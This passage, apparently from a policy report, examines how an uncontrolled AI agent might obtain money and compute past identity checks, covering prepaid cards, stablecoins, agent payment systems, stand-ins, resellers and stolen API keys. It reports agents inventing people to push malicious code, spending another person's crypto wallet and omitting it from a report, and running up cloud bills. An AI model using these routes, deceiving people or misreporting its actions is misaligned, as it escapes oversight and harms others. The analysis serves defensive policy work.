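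Acquirers also share information in a way that compute providers do not. Mastercard runs a list of merchants whose accounts acquirers have closed for reasons such as fraud, and acquirers must check it before they accept a new merchant. Entries stay on the list for five years and include the owners' names. A stand-in who loses a merchant account for fraud would therefore find it hard to open another, whereas a GPU marketplace may not know that a competitor recently removed one of its customers.

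An agent that only buys things needs a funded card, but one that sells its work for card payments needs a named human, a bank account and a plausible-looking business. It also has to keep its customers satisfied enough that they don't dispute charges. These requirements limit revenue in the inequality Qu and colleagues use for an agent that covers its own costs. An agent that already has money can ignore them until the money runs out.

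One merchant account may be enough for a whole population of copies, though. An account that brings in $200,000 a month after fees can pay for ten eight-GPU servers, and the agent faces the strict check only once. But closing that account would affect every copy, as with a shared account at a model seller. Processors also review fast growth at new merchants anyway, since it often comes before a wave of disputes. To avoid depending on one processor, the agent could find more stand-ins or ask to be paid in stablecoins.

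### Prepaid cards and electronic money

Some payment products are exempt from identification because they hold little money. In the United States, a 2011 federal rule exempts prepaid card programmes from most duties if each card holds no more than $1,000, cannot send money abroad or to other cardholders, and can be reloaded only from a bank account. The limit is $2,000 for a card that works only for one company's products. In 2016, bank regulators issued guidance that the customer identification rule does not cover ordinary gift cards that cannot be reloaded.

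American money transmitters move money for the public without being banks. Mondaq's *Know Your Stablecoin Customer* explains that they have no general duty to identify customers and must verify identity only for certain activities, including transfers above $3,000.

European limits are much lower. The current directive lets issuers skip identification for electronic money of up to €150, with online payments capped at €50 each. The new regulation keeps the €150 limit, but its exemption covers only money that can't be reloaded or exchanged for cash or cryptocurrency, and that the holder can spend only with the issuer or within a network of sellers. National supervisors decide whether to grant the exemption.

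The table compares these limits with the cost of an eight-GPU server, at the monthly price used earlier, and of a hosted model at $1 an hour. It uses an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. If the server cost half as much, the same amount would rent it for twice as long.

| Product or payment | Limit | Time on an eight-GPU server | Time on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transfer through a money transmitter | $3,000 | 4½ days | 18 weeks |
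| US gift card for one company's products | $2,000 | 3 days | 12 weeks |
| US prepaid card for general use | $1,000 | 36 hours | 6 weeks |
| EU electronic money, total on one card | €150 | 6 hours | 1 week |
| EU electronic money, one online payment today | €50 | 2 hours | 2 days |

An agent with its own large model would need 20 of the American prepaid cards, or about 115 of the European ones, to keep one copy running for a month. A seller could easily notice that many cards on a single account. Sellers can also refuse prepaid cards, as Microsoft does for Azure, because the card number shows the card's type.

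Buying the cards is another obstacle. A card bought online with another card can be traced to the holder of the card used to pay for it. Cash leaves no such trail, but the agent would need a person to pay with it in a shop.

The exemptions matter more for an agent that uses a hosted model, because one $1,000 card could pay for six weeks of use and a small server, which costs a few dollars. If the United States adopted the European limit, one card would last about a week. The lower limit would also inconvenience people without bank accounts who use prepaid cards to buy things online.

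## Stablecoins and payment systems built for software agents

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Someone who holds stablecoins in a self-custodied wallet can pay a seller without a bank account or a card. Companies check identities mainly when people exchange stablecoins for ordinary money, and an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers may never need to make that exchange.

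### From issue to redemption

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes the usual path of a stablecoin. The table follows a token that is eventually used to pay for a server.

| Step | What happens | Who checks identity |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A cryptocurrency exchange pays the issuer dollars, and the issuer creates tokens | The issuer checks the exchange |
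| Sale | The exchange sells tokens to a member of the public | The exchange checks the buyer, if it follows the rules |
| Withdrawal | The buyer moves the tokens to a self-custodied wallet | Nobody new, but the exchange can link the buyer to the wallet's address |
| Transfers | The tokens pass from wallet to wallet | Nobody |
| Purchase | A wallet pays a compute seller | Nobody, unless the seller or its payment company asks |
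| Conversion | The seller exchanges the tokens for dollars | The exchange checks the seller |
| Redemption | An exchange returns tokens to the issuer for dollars | The issuer, which already knows the exchange |

Issuers typically redeem tokens only for their direct customers, most of which are exchanges and other large companies. An issuer may therefore know very few of the people who hold its tokens. It can see every transfer on the blockchain, but only as a movement between addresses.

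Suppose an agent does some programming for a customer, receives $660 in USDC and spends it on a day's rental of an eight-GPU server. An exchange may have identified the customer who bought the USDC, and another may identify the compute seller who converts it into dollars. No company has to identify the agent, which holds the USDC in between. Investigators could still use the public ledger to find the customer and the seller, and ask both what they know about the agent's wallet.

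FATF reports cases of criminals paying for prohibited goods in stablecoins without converting them first. It says data on ordinary purchases are limited, so it is unclear how often people buy things this way.

### The issuer's power to freeze tokens

Most stablecoins run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, and the issuer usually keeps some control over the program. The issuer can put an address on a deny-list, and the program then rejects any transfer from that address. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle reserves this power over "Blocked Addresses" in its terms. Tether used its own version of this power in January 2026 to freeze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

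A stablecoin issuer doesn't need to know who holds tokens in order to freeze them. That makes freezing better suited to dealing with unsanctioned agents than most of the checks banks use, because an agent that holds tokens has an address even if it has no name. But someone first has to find the address and give the issuer a reason to freeze it.

*The Tether Freeze Regime*, by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, traces all 11,085 of Tether's freezes on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains up to 12 August 2026. For each frozen address, it compares the time between the first payment in and the freeze with the share of the money that had already left.

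| Time from first payment to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Only about a fifth of Tether's freezes in 2026 came within seven days of an address's first payment. Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on speed. That is a little too strong, because older addresses have had more time for ordinary spending, and the delay is measured from the first payment rather than from when anyone noticed something wrong. The figures also leave out addresses that Tether should have frozen but never did.

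A freeze does much more damage to an agent if it comes early. If an agent starts with $20,000 in a wallet and spends $660 a day on a server, a freeze after a week locks up about $15,400, and the agent must find new money at once. A freeze after a month locks up almost nothing. Small balances are frozen too. Among frozen addresses that held any money, 13% on Ethereum and 18% on Tron held less than $1,000.

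Tether's record is much better when a government supplies the addresses. It has frozen all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses that Bitquery found on the US sanctions list. If the US Treasury listed an agent's wallets, Tether would probably freeze those too. But sanctions normally name a person, company or government, so the Treasury might need to find somebody behind the agent first.

A freeze can take time even after a request arrives. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by AMLBot, a company that sells compliance tools, estimates that about $78 million has escaped since 2017 between requests to Tether and the resulting freezes. Tether told AMLBot that several people must approve each freeze, to prevent abuse. Bitquery describes a single controlling key, but both descriptions may be right, because the address that controls the token can itself require several signatures.

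Circle freezes far less than Tether, though estimates of the gap vary. According to Batycka, in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*, AMLBot's data show that Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze $109 million at 372. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting suspicious wallets, cites over $4 billion for Tether and more than $1 billion for Circle.

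Faster freezing would hurt more innocent people. Tether has unfrozen 1,303 addresses, after a median wait of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. Only four had ever been labeled as linked to crime, so Bitquery considers these freezes mistakes, though a missing label doesn't prove innocence. An issuer that froze every wallet resembling an agent's would freeze the funds of some honest businesses that use software to pay for servers.

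### Which rules cover a payment for compute

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is the main US law on stablecoins. From 18 January 2027 only companies with federal or state authorisation may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Exchanges and similar companies have until 18 July 2028 to stop dealing in stablecoins that don't comply.

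The OCC's final rule under the Act, dated 21 October 2026, covers matters such as reserves and requires issuers to redeem tokens within two business days in most cases. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. A November summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), lists that rule and the customer identification rule as proposals.

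*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), which FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed in June, would give issuers much the same duties as banks have. An issuer could not accept a post office box or a virtual office as a customer's physical address.

These duties would apply only to people who deal directly with the issuer. FinCEN classes other activity as the "secondary market" and leaves it outside the rule. One of its examples is a person paying a vendor from a self-custodied wallet, and an agent renting a server would make the same kind of payment. FinCEN argues that covering such transfers would require issuers to identify users all over the world, which would be nearly impossible and "could potentially cripple the industry". Someone who got tokens elsewhere and redeemed them with the issuer could become a customer, but an agent can avoid this by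 spending its tokens instead.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects a final identification rule in 2027, with compliance due 12 months later. Until then, US issuers remain under the looser rules for money transmitters.

A companion proposal from April would affect agents more. It would require issuers to be able to block or freeze transactions that violate US sanctions (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoin issuers*, 2026) and to report suspicious activity (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies propose anti-money laundering, sanctions requirements for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). Tether and Circle can already freeze tokens, so the proposal would mainly affect issuers that can't.

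FATF's "travel rule" requires an exchange that sends cryptocurrency for a customer to give the sender's and recipient's details to the company receiving it. FATF cannot enforce its standards, so the rule binds exchanges only where national law adopts it. FATF says that transfers directly between self-custodied wallets are not explicitly subject to its controls, because its standards place duties on intermediaries.

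In the United States, the equivalent duty applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for cross-border transfers and apply the requirements to cryptocurrency.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will ban anonymous accounts at cryptocurrency companies. When such a company handles a transfer to or from a self-custodied wallet, it must assess the risk and take precautions, which can include identifying the person at the other end. The regulation doesn't require identification for transfers that involve no such company.

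The outcome therefore depends on how the compute seller receives its money.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Payment to the seller's own wallet | Payment to the seller's account at a cryptocurrency company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act customer identification | Proposed, with compliance likely in 2028 | Payer not covered | Payer not covered |
| FATF travel rule | Depends on national law | Payer not covered | The company may have to ask the seller who paid |
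| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Applies from 10 July 2027 | Payer not covered | The company must assess the risk and may have to identify the payer |

A seller can ask for more identification than the law requires, as Runpod does with some cryptocurrency payments. But a seller that doesn't want to ask can take payment into its own wallet, and none of these rules would require it to identify the renter.

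### Who approves a payment by an agent

Several companies launched payment systems for agents in 2025 and 2026. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025. It is named after 402, the web's standard code for "payment required", which had gone largely unused since the 1990s.

An x402 purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent's software requests something from a seller's server, such as data or an hour of computing.
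2. The server replies with the 402 code, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's software signs a payment with the wallet's private key and repeats the request.
4. The seller, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

The whole exchange can take seconds, and the seller doesn't need to open an account for the buyer. The company that processes the payment may check the wallet's address against a sanctions list, as Coinbase does, but x402 doesn't require anyone to identify the wallet's holder. Whoever controls the wallet's key can approve a payment, and that can be the agent itself.

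The other systems mostly start with a person.

| System | Who approves the payment | Is there a verified person behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's x402 | Whoever controls the wallet's key | Not necessarily |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | A user, who signs a digital "mandate" for one purchase or for later purchases within set limits | Usually for cards, through the bank; not necessarily for stablecoins |
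| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A cardholder, who sets the agent's limits | Yes, through the card's issuer |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A cardholder, who authorises a particular agent | Yes, through the card's issuer |
| Stripe's shared payment tokens | A buyer, who approves a payment to a particular seller up to a set amount | Usually, through the card's issuer |
| Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo | Whoever controls the wallet or card | For cards, usually; for stablecoins, not necessarily |

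Google's mandates help settle disputes because a seller can show that the user agreed to the purchase. If the user is away, the agent can buy whatever fits the instructions the user signed earlier. A mandate proves that someone with the right key gave permission, so its value as an identity check depends on who issued the key and what they checked.

The bank knows the cardholder, and Visa and Mastercard also identify which company's agent is spending the money. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can use its system, and Visa gives approved agents a way to sign their requests so that a shop can tell them from other automated visitors.

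Giving an agent a limited payment permission is safer than giving it an ordinary card number. If an agent is allowed to spend up to $200 at one online shop and escapes its owner's control, it can't use that permission to rent a GPU server. The owner can also cancel the permission without cancelling the card. However, most compute sellers still accept ordinary card numbers, so an agent that has one can pay without using the new systems.

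### How much agents actually pay

x402 has the most detailed public figures because its payments appear on blockchains. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* reports over 200 million transactions by June 2026. It adds that the data firm Artemis found more than 95% of this activity to be technical signalling, with no buyer paying a seller.

Some of the remaining activity is fake. Artemis looks for wallets that pay themselves and for sellers who send buyers their money back. Its estimates vary with the period and the measure:

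- In December 2025, about 48% of transactions and 81% of the money were artificial, according to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*.
- From 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026, artificial payments averaged 64% of transactions and reached 90% on one day, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*.

Artemis keeps its detailed method secret so that projects can't evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Even simple totals vary widely between trackers. CryptoRank gives three figures for 30 days of payments: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data firm Allium and less than $2 million from Artemis.

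Activity has also been unstable. Hoang (2026), citing Artemis, reported in February that transactions had fallen by more than 92%. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* found that much of the money in late 2025 was spent on speculation, such as creating joke cryptocurrencies. In the first half of 2026, most of the money passed through a single payment contract. A payment that passes Artemis's filter may therefore not be for a service bought by an agent.

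Forkast puts real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day, with an average payment of $0.32. That daily volume would be enough to rent 42 to 60 eight-GPU servers continuously at $20,000 a month each. The average payment would rent one server for about 42 seconds, or pay for 19 minutes of a hosted model at $1 an hour. Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* later reported lower averages of about $0.11 on x402 and $0.09 on the Machine Payments Protocol.

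A few users spend more than the averages suggest. A joint analysis by Visa and Artemis found $19 million in adjusted x402 volume, roughly 90% of it from about 4,000 wallets, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Those wallets averaged about $4,300 each, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for six or seven days. Chainalysis, cited by Crypto News Navigator, found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value that agents transferred, up from 49% in early 2025.

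These volumes are a poor guide to how much an unsanctioned agent could spend, since it can send stablecoins to a seller without using x402. They are more relevant to how much it could earn. An agent that relied on x402 payments from other agents for income would be competing in a very small market, and a large population of copies would need customers outside it.

### Servers for sale to agents

Some sellers have begun to treat software as a customer. Conway, a project launched in February 2026, offered small servers, access to hosted models and web addresses to agents that paid in USDC. Its launch material described an agent that creates a wallet, signs in with it and stops running when it can no longer pay. The sign-in showed that the agent controlled the wallet but did not identify a person. Conway also published software for agents that pay their own running costs and start new copies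 of themselves.

A service like this removes the need for a sign-up form and a card, but the agent still depends on several companies. A reseller usually buys servers and model access from larger suppliers. If the reseller's customers cause trouble, those suppliers can close its account, which could stop all the agents that rely on the reseller at once. The reseller also sees which wallet pays for which machine, so it could help investigators link copies of the same agent.

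Small servers like Conway's suit only agents that use a hosted model. Decentralised networks also take payment from any wallet but have few data-centre GPUs, so for now stablecoins do more to help an agent avoid the payment check than to help it find hardware.

### Registering agents

Mastercard's registration requirement resembles the "know your agent" proposals, in which sellers ask who is behind an agent. Other schemes are open to anyone. ERC-8004, a standard for agents on Ethereum, lets anyone with a wallet add an agent to a public register, where other users can leave feedback. The register creates a lasting record but doesn't identify a person, and one operator can register as many agents as it likes.

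World, a company that scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity, released AgentKit in March 2026. It lets an agent prove that it acts for a unique human without revealing the human's name. A seller could then allow each person, say, three free trials, however many agents that person ran. Limits based on card numbers or email addresses are easier to evade because one person can have several of each, but AgentKit would require people to have their irises scanned.

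None of these schemes binds an agent that doesn't register. If sellers turned such agents away but still served people without checks, an agent could pose as a person. To prevent this, sellers would have to ask every customer to prove that they are human or registered, including customers with no connection to agents.

Stablecoin issuers could enforce registration without the sellers' help. An issuer can use an allow-list, so that its tokens move only between wallets it has approved, instead of just blocking known bad addresses. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to do this for a Swiss franc stablecoin. Banks or cryptocurrency companies would verify the holder of each self-custodied wallet before adding it to the list, and the smart contract would reject transfers involving any other wallet.

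An unregistered agent could not pay for a server with that token, even if the seller was willing to take the payment. A stand-in could still register a wallet for the agent, or the agent could use another stablecoin that the seller accepted. FATF also warns that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy for legitimate reasons. An issuer that adopted an allow-list when its competitors did not would risk losing those customers to them, which helps explain why most issuers use deny-lists.

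## How identity checks have held up against deception and theft

The best figures on how much computing power someone can get from a large cloud by lying come from court cases. In two American prosecutions, each defendant used false identities to obtain millions of dollars' worth over a period of months. Other people have opened free accounts by the hundred thousand, and thieves have run up large bills on other people's accounts. AI agents have done much less so far, although in July 2026 one invented several people on the live internet without being told to.

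### Two men who lied to cloud companies

According to *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, a Singaporean named Ho Jun Jia used stolen identities to rent cloud servers and mine cryptocurrency (run computers to earn new coins). Prosecutors say he used the identity and card details of a Californian video-game developer from October 2017 to February 2018, and also the identities of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. He opened accounts with AWS and Google Cloud, left more than $5 million of usage unpaid, and was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data.

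Those American charges are only allegations, but Ho pleaded guilty in Singapore, where a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in June 2022. The Star (2022) valued the services at about $5.4 million. That would pay for more than 50 eight-GPU servers for five months, at the earlier figure of $20,000 a month per server.

Charles O. Parks III, from Nebraska, registered numerous accounts under various names and company affiliations, and obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

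Both men needed far more computing power than a new account's quota allowed, and both got it by lying to the providers. Parks told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. Asking customers what the machines are for may therefore fail to expose a liar who can describe a plausible business.

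The prosecutors do not say how long either man waited for approval, but the dates limit how long it could have been. Parks later boasted in a video that he had spent the first ten days of the year writing his mining software and had bought a Mercedes by April. If the boast is roughly true, the checks delayed him by three months at most, and probably much less, since he needed time to earn the money. Ho's whole operation, including any wait, lasted about five months.

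Unpaid bills seem to have caused both men more trouble than the checks at sign-up. Parks's providers asked him about suspicious data usage and his growing debts, and he put them off for a while. Ho persuaded his providers to let him pay later, and the game developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. Prosecutors did not say how either fraud was discovered.

Police and courts acted much more slowly than the providers did. Singapore's police arrested Ho in September 2019, about 19 months after his mining ended, and Parks pleaded guilty more than three years after his own mining ended.

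Both frauds were also unusually successful. People AWS turned away at sign-up would not appear in court records, and neither would fraudsters who were never caught. The cases show that the checks of the time could fail on a large scale, but not how often they failed.

### Free accounts by the hundred thousand

Many cloud companies give new customers a small amount of free computing. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group in South Africa that tried to get its computing from these offers. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019 and found that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service for running web applications.

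Software did most of this work. At its peak in November 2022, it opened three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site where programmers share and run code. That would be 4,300 to 7,200 accounts a day if it ran without a break. The software got through both the CAPTCHA and the emailed code that GitHub required at sign-up.

However, the group got little from each account. MalwareTips' *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts*, a forum post, repeats estimates by the security company Sysdig that a free GitHub account cost the provider about $15 a month in computing, and that accounts at Heroku and similar companies cost $7 to $10. At $10 each, it would take 2,000 accounts to match the cost of renting one eight-GPU server, and free accounts seldom include the GPUs that a large model needs. Sysdig also calculated that providers would lose more than $100,000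 for each coin of the cryptocurrency Monero the group mined, when a coin was worth $146.

So the CAPTCHA did little to limit the number of accounts, and the providers' main protection was the small allowance on each one. Some of the group's accounts also ran up unpaid bills, probably on fake or stolen cards. One of the largest that Unit 42 found was $190, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for about seven hours. Unit 42 suspects that others were much larger.

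A free account might be enough to hold a copy of an agent that calls a hosted model, but the copy would still need separate access to the model. The accounts might also not last. Unit 42 gives no typical account lifetime, but says the group tried to use as much processing time as possible before losing access.

### What it costs to pass a phone check

Vendors openly sell ways to get past phone checks. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, introduced an index of what these vendors charge to verify a fake account. The index covers more than 500 online platforms and every country.

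The researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses prices from four of them at a time and keeps the others in reserve. It also records how many verifications each vendor has in stock. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025 and the cost of a thousand verifications at those prices.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Cost of 1,000 |
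|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The Japanese price is about 60 times the Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. An identity check at the phone company can therefore make every later phone check more expensive to pass. This helps a seller only if it requires a number from such a country, because otherwise the buyer can use a cheap number from elsewhere.

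A listed price doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt, including failures, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference depended on whether the number belonged to a physical SIM card, because platforms find those numbers harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

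A large population of agents would probably not exhaust the supply of account verifications, because vendors keep millions available for the United States and the United Kingdom. Demand does affect prices a little. In the 30 days before national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts.

Governments have some influence over this market too. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications. Vendors based in Russia still sell verifications for other countries. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply the market.

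A phone check is less of a deterrent when the account is worth more. A $4.93 verification would cancel out about half a month's value from a free account that provides $10 of computing a month, but it would add almost nothing to a $20,000 server bill. Prices for cloud accounts may also differ, because the platforms that the University of Cambridge names are mostly consumer services. The index covers only phone verification, so it doesn't show what it costs to get past an identity document check or a live face check.

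### What AI agents have managed so far

RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for the skills an agent needs to self-replicate, comes closest to measuring how agents handle these obstacles. Its tasks include passing a KYC check to use a financial service and buying compute from a cloud provider. The rise from under 5% to over 60% refers to 11 of its 20 tasks.

AISI found that the leading models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The tests used simplified versions of the real steps, so the results don't show that an agent could get past a bank's or a cloud provider's staff. The results are also more than a year old, and models have become considerably more capable since.

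A success rate on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing a whole sequence. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time. But if it could try ten times without consequences, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 75%. A check is therefore more useful if the seller remembers failed applicants, as OpenAI might by blocking people who try to verify several accounts.

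In July 2026, AISI saw agents use false identities outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created a GitHub account, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. It then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The agent had passed whatever checks GitHub made at sign-up, but the maintainer read the submission, saw that the code was malicious and refused it.

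Other agents working on the same challenge later found and used the accounts this one had left behind, so they never had to sign up.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route. It is uncertain whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

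None of these actions was a purchase. Three other incidents in 2026 came closer to one:

- In May, an agent with access to its operator's AWS account started five large machines and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.
- In June, an OpenAI agent paid fees on a cryptocurrency test network with tokens from another person's wallet, as Qazinform reports in *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*. The tokens had no monetary value. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, notes that the agent left the spending out of its report.
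- In September, a software executive said that an agent he had asked to fix a problem on his computer had also signed him up for AWS services, according to Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*.

The May and September accounts come from small websites and may be wrong in their details. In all three cases, the agent used an account or wallet that already belonged to a person. There seems to be no clear public case from 2026 of an agent opening a paid account entirely on its own, although a seller might not notice such a case or might not disclose it.

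The May incident also shows that an existing account can provide much more computing capacity than a new one. The five machines had 48 virtual processors each, or 240 in total. The default quota for ordinary machines in AWS's European guide is five virtual processors, so an agent with a new account on those terms could not have started any of them.

### Stand-ins and resellers

A stand-in, as Shenzhen University's intermediary probably was, can pass a check at purchase with genuine documents, so stricter document checks would not reveal who else will use the account. But relying on an individual stand-in is risky, because they can close the account, keep the money or go to the police, and they may become nervous if the seller asks questions. An agent with 50 accounts from 50 stand-ins would need all of them to keep cooperating.

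Resellers offer the same service on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through commercial resellers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of about 670 each. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. It replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned with new ones.

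The accusation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and campaigns for export controls on China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in February. But Anthropic is well placed to count accounts on its own service, and its estimate of the reseller's size does not depend on who the reseller's customers were.

An agent could buy access from such a reseller. It would not need to recruit anyone, because the reseller already has the accounts. It would have to pay the reseller's price, and it would lose access if the reseller went out of business. But if Anthropic banned one account, the reseller could move the agent to another, perhaps without the agent noticing.

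Anthropic connected the accounts partly through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and internet addresses, details a seller can collect without asking for a passport. It has since tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Its passport and selfie checks began two months after it published the accusation, so the 24,000 accounts are not evidence of how well those checks work.

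### Stolen access to existing accounts

Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the account holder's expense. If the seller checks the account holder's identity at all, it does so when the account is opened, so a thief can use a stolen key without going through that check.

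METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that it had suffered a theft of this kind. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from a server that one of its researchers had set up. They used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR for free.

The developer knew who its customer was. Even if it had demanded incorporation papers, the directors' passports and a face check every year, the thieves would still have had a working key. Only someone who noticed the unusual usage could have stopped them.

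METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. Its researchers routinely use models heavily and see many odd error messages, so these did not stand out. Not all of its staff could see on its dashboard when the account was hitting its limits. METR wasn't paying, so no budget ran out, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

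METR says the attackers came from outside, so this was not one of its test agents escaping. In May, a second group attacked METR, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to advanced models. The group used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses, but METR found no sign that the attackers obtained any private data.

A paying customer may notice a theft sooner, but the bill can grow very quickly. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a three-person company in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. One of its developers wrote on Reddit that thieves used the company's Google key to run up about $82,000 in two days in February 2026. Smith, in *AI Token Jacking*, relays another case in which the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Smith also reports that criminals pass stolen keys to unofficial resellers within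 minutes. A customer of such a reseller, whether a person or an AI agent, might be using stolen access without knowing it.

The table compares these thefts with the two frauds. The daily averages are rough because the start and end dates are.

| Case | Route | Value obtained | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | False identities | Over $5 million | About 5 months | $33,000 |
| Parks | False names and companies | Over $3.5 million | About 8 months | $14,000 |
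| METR's key | Stolen access | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | $29,000 |
| Mexican company's key | Stolen access | About $82,000 | 2 days | $41,000 |

The thefts yielded as much per day as the frauds but ended sooner. At $1 an hour for a hosted model, the METR credits would have run nearly 1,200 agents continuously for the three weeks. They would have run far fewer agents on a more expensive model, and they could not have run any after METR cancelled the key.

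Sellers can limit these losses with spending caps and alerts. They could also ask customers to prove their identity again when an account's usage jumps. But a company whose software runs overnight may have nobody awake to respond, and the check would interrupt many honest customers who had become busier. A cap the account holder chose in advance would cause less trouble.

### How far evidence about people applies to agents

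The evidence on free accounts applies most directly to AI agents, because software was already opening the accounts. If a simple program could open several GitHub accounts a minute in 2022, a capable agent could presumably do the same unless GitHub has improved its defences. The evidence on stolen API keys also applies well, because a key works for whoever holds it and an agent's requests look much the same to the seller as those from a human thief's software.

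The prosecutions are harder to apply to AI agents. An agent could certainly have written Parks's story about 10,000 students, and it could correspond with several providers at once. But Parks also ran real companies and had bank accounts. Ho and Parks could speak on the telephone as themselves or somebody else, sign papers and appear in person if necessary. An agent might manage the telephone calls but would need a human stand-in for the rest.

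Their cases are also old. Ho's fraud ended in early 2018 and Parks's in 2021, so cloud companies have had time to learn from them. Many new customers now start with a GPU quota of zero, which would have slowed both men, although each persuaded providers to raise his limits. Someone using the same methods today might not be able to obtain $5 million of computing.

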